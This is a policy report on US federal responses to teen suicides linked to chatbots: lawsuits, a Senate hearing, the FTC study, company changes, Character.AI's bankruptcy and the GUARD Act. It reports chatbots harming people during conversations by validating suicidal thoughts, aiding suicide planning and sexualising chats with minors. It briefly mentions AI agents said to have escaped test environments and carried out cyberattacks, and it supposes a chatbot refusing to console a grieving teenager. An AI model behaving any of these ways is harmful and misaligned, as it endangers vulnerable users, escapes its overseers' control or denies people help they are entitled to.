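# US federal responses to chatbot suicide cases: the Senate hearing, the FTC inquiry and the bills in Congress

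## The two deaths and the Senate hearing of September 2025

In 2024 and 2025, the families of two American teenagers who had died by suicide sued the makers of two chatbots, Character.AI and ChatGPT. Character.AI is a well-known app for AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friendship, a romance or some other lasting relationship with the user. Its users talk with invented or imitated characters. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that is not sold mainly as a companion. A parent from each family testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, days after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, had ordered seven companies to explain how they test and limit companion chatbots. Several bills in Congress followed.

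The distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots is hard to draw, but it matters because a law written for one may miss the other. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his written testimony for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, Torney (2025) counted a general-purpose chatbot as a companion whenever someone uses it for emotional or mental health support. By that definition, ChatGPT could start as a homework tool and become a companion without any change to the product. Each of the later bills draws the distinction differently.

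### The two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in 2024, after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had hired both men, in a Florida federal court. She alleged that a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character encouraged her son shortly before he killed himself, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026). She also says that chatbots drew him into sexual role-play, posed as licensed psychotherapists and never pointed him to human help when he wrote of suicide. The founders moved to dismiss the case. Garcia testified that the defence had invoked the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and that the court had "so far" rejected that argument. She said the company also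 claimed her son's last messages as trade secrets and that she had not been allowed to read them. On 7 January 2026, before any trial on whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, a court filing showed that all the defendants had agreed to settle. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, KEYT reported, and none of the filings disclosed terms. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit, leaving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

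Adam Raine, of Orange County, California, was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress and helped him plan his death. They also fault ChatGPT's design, because OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material but did not apply it to conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a blog post on safeguards it hoped to improve. The case is still open. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with a dozen others against the company so that one court could handle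 their shared evidence and legal questions, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. If the court agrees, the strict standards of product liability law would not apply.

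### What the parents told the subcommittee

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held the hearing on 16 September 2025. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, presided, and Dick Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as the first major one by US lawmakers on the safety of AI chatbots. Three parents and two experts testified under oath. Their statements appear in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). The parents' claims about the companies' conduct remain allegations.

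The first witness, a mother from East Texas, appeared as Jane Doe. Her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. She limited his screen time, and he had no social media. Over the following months, she said, he had panic attacks, became paranoid, lost weight and harmed himself. She later found sexual content in his chats, along with encouragement to hurt himself and a message that presented killing his parents as an understandable response to their limits on his screen time. He was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified.

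Doe had also sued Character.AI, and much of her testimony was about the company's response. She said it forced the case into arbitration, a private alternative to court, under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15. The contract capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration. Hawley and other senators called the $100 an offer, and Doe agreed when Hawley described it that way, but in her prepared account she described it as a cap. She asked Congress to pass children's online safety legislation, require safety testing and outside certification before release, and guarantee that families can bring such claims in open court.

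Garcia blamed the way Character.AI had designed its chatbots to seem human, citing their lifelike mannerisms, replies that mirror a child's emotions, and a memory that builds a psychological profile of the user. She said the platform had no way to alert an adult. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked her which one change would matter most. Garcia called for proper testing before release, publication of the companies' own research, and age verification (requiring evidence of age, not just a birth date) to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots.

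Matthew Raine complained about a product that he and his wife had thought was a study aid. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT displayed hotline numbers but said it continued the conversation anyway. He also blamed the rushed launch, citing press reports that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week. He objected that OpenAI's systems flagged messages about self-harm internally but nobody told the parents.

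Raine's one request was that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o. Under questioning, he told Britt that parental controls were "the very, very minimum", since he would not want a 20-year-old to have such conversations either. He also argued that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide with a minor, because it already refused to discuss some politically sensitive topics. This is a fair point about what is technically possible, but ChatGPT would still have to detect the subject when a teenager raises it indirectly.

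### The surveys and the tests

Torney cited a nationally representative Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and over half used one regularly. *Critical questions for Congress in examining the harm of AI chatbots* (Keesing and Sunderland, 2025) reports that about one in three relied on companions for social interaction or relationships. That figure is probably more relevant to the harms under discussion.

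A second statistic, that only 37% of parents knew, came up repeatedly at the hearing. In his footnotes, Torney attributes it to a different Common Sense study, published in 2024, of teenagers' use of generative AI in general. Neither study, as he cited them, established that most parents of companion users were unaware of the companions, though presenting the 37% alongside the 72%, as the oral testimony did, can easily give that impression.

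His other evidence came from tests that Common Sense Media ran with a Stanford Medicine laboratory for mental health innovation. Researchers opened accounts modelled on teenagers, wrote messages about self-harm, eating disorders, sex and mental illness, and judged the replies. Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations with clear self-harm or suicide content. In one case it joined a tester in planning a suicide. *The Washington Post* reviewed the tests and corroborated many of the results. ChatGPT and the teen version of Google's Gemini responded enthusiastically to testers who described symptoms of psychosis.

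Torney also offered an explanation for failures in long exchanges like Adam Raine's. A language model can only work from a limited amount of text at a time, and a growing conversation crowds out the safety instructions. This would explain why a chatbot can pass a short test but still fail a user after months of conversation.

A weakness of the tests is that Torney's testimony included neither the number of conversations behind the one-in-five figure nor a comparable rate for the other companies. Some of the difficulty comes from the companies' own rules. In written answers of 21 October, Torney explained that posing as a teenager to test safeguards technically breaches the terms of service of nearly every major platform (Torney, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*). OpenAI's policies, for instance, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". He asked for legal protection for good-faith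 researchers and ranked the companies by cooperation, with OpenAI, Google, Snap and Anthropic near the top and Meta and Character.AI in the lowest group.

Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), told the senators that puberty makes the brain unusually sensitive to social feedback well before the capacity for self-restraint matures. He argued that a chatbot that agrees with almost everything supplies that feedback without limit. It also takes up hours in which a teenager might have quarrelled and made up with a friend, which is how young people learn empathy and compromise. The developmental research behind this argument is extensive, but he had much less research on chatbots to cite. Prinstein (2025) noted in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that several of the papers he cited were preprints or preliminary data, including an unpublished manuscript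 behind his estimate that 10 to 20% of children under 13 use generative AI.

### What this evidence can show about cause

The chat logs are the strongest evidence in the two cases. They record what the software produced and when, and a court can consider them alongside other evidence about the person's life. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot, or with a different reply at a critical moment. Raine told Hawley he believed Adam would be alive had ChatGPT answered one particular message differently. He may well be right, but a jury would have to decide that from all the evidence, including any OpenAI presents.

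For teenagers in general, the evidence is weaker. Prinstein's written answers, *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein* (2025), report a consistent association between using AI for companionship and greater loneliness and worse mental health. Companions could be making teenagers lonelier, lonely teenagers could be seeking out companions, or both. Prinstein's research agenda reflects this uncertainty by giving first priority to studies that follow young people over many years. He also proposed experiments comparing how adolescents handle a disagreement with a person and with an agreeable chatbot.

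According to Raine, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated in an interview with the commentator Tucker Carlson that 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. This figure also calls for caution. ChatGPT has so many users that some people who die by suicide will have used it whatever its effect on them, so the estimate is not a count of deaths it caused. It does convey how many chances the company has to help, and Altman conceded in the same interview that "maybe we could have been more proactive".

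Common Sense Media tested how chatbots respond, which avoids the question of whether they cause suicides. The tests show that Meta AI often failed under the testers' prompts, but they don't measure how often real teenagers receive such replies or what they do afterwards. Evidence of such failures may be enough to justify a safety rule. Prinstein argued that Congress need not wait for long-term studies, and the evidence supports him on this narrower point. A chatbot that responds to an explicit suicide threat without offering crisis help has a defect worth fixing, whatever its effect on suicide rates turns out to be.

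### Remedies, and the companies' replies

Liability in court had by far the most support among the senators. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, announced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies under federal law for harm their systems cause. He said a lawsuit "gets their attention in a hurry". Hawley called letting people sue "the reform we ought to start with". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, compared a chatbot to a car with defective brakes and rejected the defence that a chatbot is a service, which OpenAI now raises in San Francisco. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also promoted their Kids Online Safety Act, which would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. An earlier version had passed the Senate 91 to 3 and stalled in the House. The Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt discusses dangers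 of AI chatbots in Senate Judiciary subcommittee* (2025) recorded that Britt wanted companies held to account for "sensual" chats with minors.

The proposals for age limits came mainly from the witnesses. Torney told Britt there should be "no AI companions for minors", along with robust age assurance, which covers both age verification and estimates of age from behaviour. Blackburn observed that the law forbids selling alcohol to children or taking them to a strip club, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether chatbots should interact with young users at all. Neither senator proposed a ban at the hearing, but the GUARD Act later included one. In his October answers, Torney set out a more conditional rule, under which a company could not offer a child any companion *capable* of encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual talk or promoting secrecy, among other things. That wording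 would still allow companies to offer children companions without those capabilities.

Doe, Garcia and Torney argued firmly for safety testing, but no senator described how it would work. Blumenthal mentioned a broader framework for AI oversight that he and Hawley had drafted, and suggested that chatbots might need separate action. Prinstein asked for a ban on chatbots posing as therapists and for frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human. Klobuchar asked whether any witness favoured using federal law to stop the states from regulating AI, a form of preemption, and none did.

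No company representatives testified. Hawley said he had invited them and had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone. Blackburn read out her office phone number twice for the absent executives and raised the possibility of a subpoena.

On the morning of the hearing, before it began, OpenAI's Altman published a post, "Teen Safety, Freedom, and Privacy", promising changes to ChatGPT. Hawley held it up at the hearing and said the companies could not be trusted, but Torney had written that OpenAI's plan to contact families in a crisis was "an important first step". Meta had already said it would revise its chatbot rules, after the leak of an internal document that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Torney said his researchers were still getting harmful replies from Meta AI on 12 September, four days before the hearing. The senators heard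 Character.AI's position only from Doe and Garcia, who were suing the company and described its legal defences.

Two days later Hawley wrote to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, demanding all their communications about chatbot policies by 17 October 2025. The letters widened an investigation of Meta that he had opened in August, and they offered to negotiate confidentiality for proprietary material. Zuckerberg had declined to testify, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), and Meta's answer to the first demand was due on 19 September. Hawley's letter also overstated the survey evidence. It claimed that "more than seventy percent of American children" now use chatbots, but the survey had measured the share of teenagers who had ever tried a companion. The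 letters were requests from a subcommittee chairman and lacked the legal force of the subpoena that Blackburn had threatened.

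## The FTC's orders to seven companies and what the companies changed

Unlike Hawley's letters, the FTC's demands carried legal force. On 10 September 2025, six days before the hearing, the agency resolved to study AI companions under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for research. A 6(b) order does not accuse its recipient of breaking the law. The answers could fill the largest gap in the evidence the senators heard, because outside researchers mostly lack what the companies know about how real teenagers use their chatbots.

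### How a 6(b) study works

The three commissioners then in office, all Republicans, voted unanimously to start the study. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) notes that President Trump had removed the two Democrats earlier in the year. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cites media reports that some companies released companions without adequately checking the risks to children. It mentions sexual role-play and instructions for dangerous acts. It also warns that children may confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend, and that companies may then sell what they learn.

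Each order required the company to file a special report within 45 days of service, which put the deadline in late October 2025. A company official had to swear to the report. In a cover letter, the Commission's secretary asked each company for a call by 25 September to discuss timing and format, and staff could agree to narrow a question (Tabor, 2025). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a recipient can also petition the FTC to limit or quash an order, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce one.

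The public sees little of what the companies submit. The FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or without names, and it generally gives a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything marked confidential. These inquiries usually lead to a staff report with recommendations for lawmakers and companies.

DLA Piper says the FTC does not use the companies' answers for law enforcement, though they can influence which cases it brings later. To sue a company, the agency would open a separate investigation and look for violations of the ban on unfair or deceptive conduct. If a staff report found, for example, that companies often advertised chatbots as safe for teenagers after the chatbots had failed the companies' own tests, nobody would be penalised as a result of the report alone, but investigators could use it to decide what to examine.

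### What the FTC asked

The seven recipients were Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. Meta owns Instagram, so the orders reached six corporate groups. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* defines an AI companion broadly, as a generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. That definition covers ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Character.AI, so the FTC did not have to separate companions from general-purpose chatbots.

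Most of the 23 numbered questions cover the period since January 2022, and many require separate answers for children under 13, teenagers and young adults. Several concern money, including monthly revenue by age group. The companies also had to describe any feature designed to keep users chatting longer and report how many minutes a day people spend with the product, at the median and the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile matters more here because an average would not show the small group of users who talk to a chatbot for hours.

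The order requires each company to explain how it designs and approves characters, and to identify the 100 most popular in each age group. Each company must also disclose its internal decisions on how much sexual conversation to allow and provide statistics on how often minors received it.

The FTC asked about testing both before and after release. Each company had to list every safeguard it considered, explain why it rejected any of them, give the job title of whoever approved each release, and hand over documents recording concerns raised by its employees. If the companies answered fully, the FTC now has the kind of evidence that Matthew Raine could cite only from press reports when he complained of rushed testing.

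Other questions cover age limits, including any age verification or estimation methods a company considered and rejected, and how many users turned on each parental control. The order also covers what companies told users and parents about risks, and what they do with the contents of conversations, including whether they sell them to third parties.

In its announcement, the FTC also said it wanted to know how companies comply with its rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). That law requires many online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, so it does little for teenagers as old as Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine.

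### The commissioners' positions and the missing report

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson presented the study as a way to protect children while keeping the United States ahead in a new industry. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had been asking for the study since the spring. In her statement on the vote, *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she said she was troubled by reports that employees had warned their companies about releasing companion chatbots without enough protection for young users.

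Mark Meador emphasized enforcement the most. His statement began with Adam Raine's death and called chatbots "products like any other", whose makers must obey consumer protection law (Meador, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*). He wrote that the Commission "should not hesitate to act" if later investigations found violations. But in an interview that November, he opposed "any kind of ex ante regulation of an entire industry", meaning rules set before anyone has shown that a particular company did wrong (Miller and Kowarski, 2025, *FTC's Meador sees 'real harm' to kids from AI chatbots*).

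By early December 2026, almost 15 months after the vote, the FTC had not published a report. In June, Ferguson said one was coming. He told Miller and Swift (*US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, 2026) that lawmakers were relying on anecdotes and prominent incidents and that the report could give them evidence. He also expected it to guide the agency's enforcement, though he signalled a cautious start.

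The wait is not unusual. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders for a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and the FTC (2025) issued the staff report about a year later, on 17 January 2025. Its study of social media and video streaming services took from December 2020 to September 2024. But chatbots change faster than those subjects, and a report describing products as of October 2025 would already miss most of the changes described below. The Commission has also shrunk, with only Ferguson and Meador left by April 2026, according to Lima-Strong (2026).

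### The separate investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the agency had opened the case that summer. It is a law enforcement investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts and could end in civil penalties. Anthropic had not received a 6(b) order in 2025.

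Little of the confirmed information concerns children. As background to the investigation, CBS News described incidents in which the two companies' AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026), a summary of the CBS and ABC reports, officials did not describe the specific conduct they were examining. There is no public sign that the investigation grew out of the companion study.

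### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the most extensive changes. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat, the core of its product, for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Those users could still make stories and videos with its characters. To find minors who had given a false birth date, the company combined its own age prediction software with checks by Persona, an age verification firm. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called the steps "more conservative than our peers". In 2026 the company added stronger monitoring of conversations and more help for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

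This largely removes the kind of relationship that Garcia described to the senators for teenagers whom Character.AI correctly identifies, but it does nothing for those who pass as adults. No one can say how many do unless the company publishes how often its age checks fail.

OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT but released parental controls on 29 September 2025. The controls work only once a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. The teenager's account then filters out more graphic content and romantic or violent role-play, and the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off its memory. If OpenAI's software detects signs of serious self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and may alert the parent. These alerts address Raine's complaint about the lack of any warning, though he would have received one only if Adam had agreed to link his account.

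The controls were also easy to avoid. In October 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account.

In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which addresses that weakness because it needs no action from a parent. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age, the times of day the person is active and how they use ChatGPT. Anyone it classes as a minor gets the teenage protections automatically, and an adult classed wrongly can prove their age with a selfie through Persona. A new account gives the software little behaviour to go on, so Fowler's trick may still work for a while.

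OpenAI also changed its models. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote and scored that test itself. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, as Raine had asked, but said the reason was low use.

After its chatbot rules leaked in August 2025, Meta began training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or talk romantically with them. In October it promised controls that would let parents block AI characters and see the topics their children discussed. In January 2026, before those controls were ready, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters. The suspension covered people who had given a teenager's birth date and those Meta's software flagged as probably under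 18. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, the product that had failed Common Sense Media's crisis tests.

Google and Snap already had parental controls for their chatbots when the orders arrived. Parents can use Google's Family Link to turn off Gemini for a younger child, and Snap's Family Center to stop Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, from replying to a teenager. Like OpenAI's parental controls, these controls work only if a parent knows about them. Google had also begun estimating the ages of some American users from their searches and YouTube viewing.

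xAI offers a Kids Mode for Grok, with content filters. Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that it produced sexual and violent material even in that mode. Grok also did not verify ages. Torney called it "among the worst we've seen".

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford's mental health laboratory independently tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude. The chatbots had become better at responding to explicit mentions of suicide but still missed warning signs spread over a longer conversation. The testers judged them unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The results fit Torney's account of safeguards weakening as a conversation gets longer. The tests predate OpenAI's age prediction and Meta's suspension, so they cannot show whether those two measures work.

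### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of its users' conversations

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts, and proposed to sell or license substantially all its assets. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reported that at least seven families had sued the company over suicides or other harm, and that the lawsuits hastened its financial decline.

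The assets up for auction included Character.AI users' conversations. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had ended open-ended chat for those minors a year earlier but kept what they wrote. The state attorneys general say the records link each chat to a user's profile and include risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to the summary of their filing in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

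On 27 October the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on what data a company may sell and on what terms. In its filing, the Trustee called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous". The policy allowed a transfer of personal data if the company was sold, but the company had updated it on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The chatbot told users who asked that it was a "safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without their permission.

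Judge Brendan Shannon at first declined to require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson to the role on 18 November. By then the company had named an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bidder was formed a day before it made the offer and that the deal set no privacy limits on its use of the data.

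Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and any AI models trained on it, from Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. Their reasoning, which Jones (2026) sets out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, is that a model can retain personal details from its training data, so deleting a child's chats does not necessarily remove them from a model that learned from them. The states cited earlier FTC cases as precedent. In 2022, the agency required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data collected from children under 13 through its Kurbo app. Those orders followed FTC allegations of unlawful data collection, and nobody has yet proved that Character.AI's models were trained on unlawfully collected data.

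The auction led to a higher price and a concession. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said adults' accounts and chat histories would move with the platform so that adults could keep using it, and that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data.

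That only partly meets the states' most urgent objection. The sale includes the AI models, whatever data trained them. If the company mistook a minor for an adult, that minor's data would presumably be transferred with the adults' data. The announcement also doesn't make clear what happens to the data of someone who chatted at 15 and has since turned 18. It includes a promise not to transfer children's data, but no promise to delete it. The sale still needs approval from Shannon, who has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company hopes to complete the deal by the end of the month.

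## The GUARD Act and its ban on AI companions for minors

The GUARD Act would bar every company from offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and require age verification to enforce the ban. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors voluntarily and was free to reverse that decision. Hawley was circulating a draft of the bill within a month of the September hearing, according to Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025). He introduced it on 28 October 2025 with Britt and three Democrats, Blumenthal, Mark Warner of Virginia and Chris Murphy of Connecticut. By the following spring it had 19 cosponsors, six of them Republicans. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026.

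The committee replaced the whole text before sending the bill to the full Senate. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both versions. Much of the criticism concerns the original text, and some reports of the committee vote also described it. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, for example, gave the original maximum fine.

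| Provision | Original, October 2025 | Committee version, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age verification | All AI chatbots | AI companions only |
| Test for a companion | Design that encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Behaviour that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction in specified ways |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start only |
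| Suicide and violence offence | Users of any age | Minors only |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas and any necessary regulations | No subpoena clause; regulations cannot add new requirements |

### Which chatbots count as companions

Under the committee's definition, an AI companion must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user". It must also do at least one of three things: persistently express affection or attachment, engage in interactions involving the user's emotional disclosures, or maintain a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

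A role-play character like the one Sewell Setzer talked to clearly qualifies as an AI companion under the GUARD Act, because it keeps the same persona, presents itself as a fictional character and simulates a relationship.

A homework assistant usually would not count as an AI companion under the GUARD Act. It may have a name and praise a student's work, but it doesn't claim to be a character or show lasting attachment. If it can only answer algebra questions, it probably isn't a chatbot under the bill either, because the bill excludes software confined to a narrow purpose. A broader assistant is harder to classify if it responds with sympathy when a student says she is failing and hates herself.

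General-purpose chatbots raise the same difficulty more often. Suppose a 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT for schoolwork writes that his grandfather has died, and ChatGPT consoles him and asks what his grandfather was like. The boy has made an emotional disclosure and the chatbot has engaged with it. Whether that makes ChatGPT a companion may depend on how a court reads "sustained". If the word applies only to the relationship, one consoling exchange could count as an "emotional interaction". If it also applies to the interaction, a single evening probably wouldn't count, but months of such conversations might.

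The new definition depends on how a chatbot behaves, which can vary between users and change during a conversation. But a company must verify a user's age when the user opens an account, before any conversation. A cautious company could verify everyone, or it could train its chatbot to avoid emotional subjects with anyone it hasn't verified. A chatbot trained that way might refuse to talk with the grieving boy about his loss.

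### Age verification and the ban

Everyone who uses an AI companion would need an account. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, and on that day companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its holder proved they were an adult. New users would have to prove their age when they signed up, and companies would have to repeat the age check periodically.

To check a user's age, a company could accept a government identity document, or age information that a bank, an operating system or an app store holds from an earlier identity check. It could also use "any other commercially reasonable method". That might include estimating age from a selfie, or even OpenAI's age prediction, but the process must give "reasonable certainty", which the bill does not define. Entering a birth date or ticking a box would not be enough.

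The bill would let companies collect only the data they needed to verify a user's age. They would have to encrypt it in transit and delete it once they no longer needed it, and they could not sell or share it. A company could hire a contractor to do the age checks but would remain liable for them.

If the age check identified a user as a minor, the company would have to block that person from all its AI companions. The bill has no exception for parental consent and applies the same ban to a 17-year-old as to a seven-year-old. Because the duty depends on the result of the check, a company with a sound process probably wouldn't break the ban if a teenager got through with a parent's identity document.

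### Disclosures and criminal offences

The disclosure rules apply to all chatbots. Each must state at the start of a conversation that it is an AI system and must not claim to be human when a user asks. It also must not pose as a licensed professional, which Garcia says Character.AI's chatbots did with her son. It must state that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, both at the start of the conversation and at "reasonably regular intervals". The committee kept this repeated disclaimer but removed the half-hourly reminder that the chatbot is not human, although Prinstein had asked the senators for frequent reminders of that kind.

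The two criminal offences also cover all chatbots. One concerns chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct, or erotically describe or simulate such conduct to them. The other concerns chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, harm themselves or carry out imminent violence or homicide. Each carries a fine but no prison term.

Prosecutors would have to prove that a company made the chatbot publicly available knowing that it did these things, or with "reckless disregard" for whether it did. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known, serious risk. One unforeseen reply would probably not meet that standard. A company would face a much greater risk of conviction if it released a chatbot after its own tests had repeatedly produced sexual replies to minors.

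The GUARD Act gives companies a reason to avoid thorough testing, because testing produces evidence of what they knew. Reason Foundation's *The Senate's GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, a libertarian critique, objects that the bill has no safe harbour for developers who document their tests and respond to the risks they find. Such a protection could encourage testing, but Congress would have to write it so that companies could not escape liability with paperwork alone.

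The committee narrowed both offences. The original sexual offence covered designing a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors, while the new one concerns what a chatbot actually does. In the suicide offence, the committee replaced "encourages, promotes, or coerces" with "solicits, induces, or coerces". Under the new wording, a company in a case like Adam Raine's could argue that validating suicidal thoughts, as his parents say ChatGPT did, does not induce anyone to act on them.

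### Enforcement and state law

The US Attorney General could sue companies that broke the bill's rules on age verification, companions or disclosures, and could seek court orders, restitution and civil penalties. State attorneys general could seek only court orders to stop violations. The bill gives families no right to sue, although lawsuits were the remedy senators favoured most at the hearing.

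The bill would not preempt state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users. It is unclear how a court would compare laws that protect users in different ways. For instance, a state might let 16-year-olds use companions with a parent's consent but require the company to alert parents in a crisis. That law would be weaker than the GUARD Act on access but stronger on emergencies.

### The case for a ban

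Supporters argue that companies have had their chance to regulate themselves. "I'm done with 'trust us'," Senator Richard Blumenthal said before the committee vote, according to his office's *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved by Senate*. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Garcia similarly criticized Character.AI's own age limit, calling the company's age verification plan "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work.

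Bereaved parents lobbied for strict rules. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that they wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees before the vote and that some attended it. RAINN, the largest US organisation against sexual violence, endorsed the bill because companies let chatbots mimic affection for children. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, was more reserved. In its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), it called the bill encouraging and said it looked forward to working with the sponsors.

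The most practical argument for mandatory age checks is that other protections depend on them. In *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (2026), the human rights lawyer Danai Nhando compares the GUARD Act with a rival Senate bill built on parental controls. Those controls apply only to users the company has already identified as minors, so a child who gives a false birth date largely avoids them.

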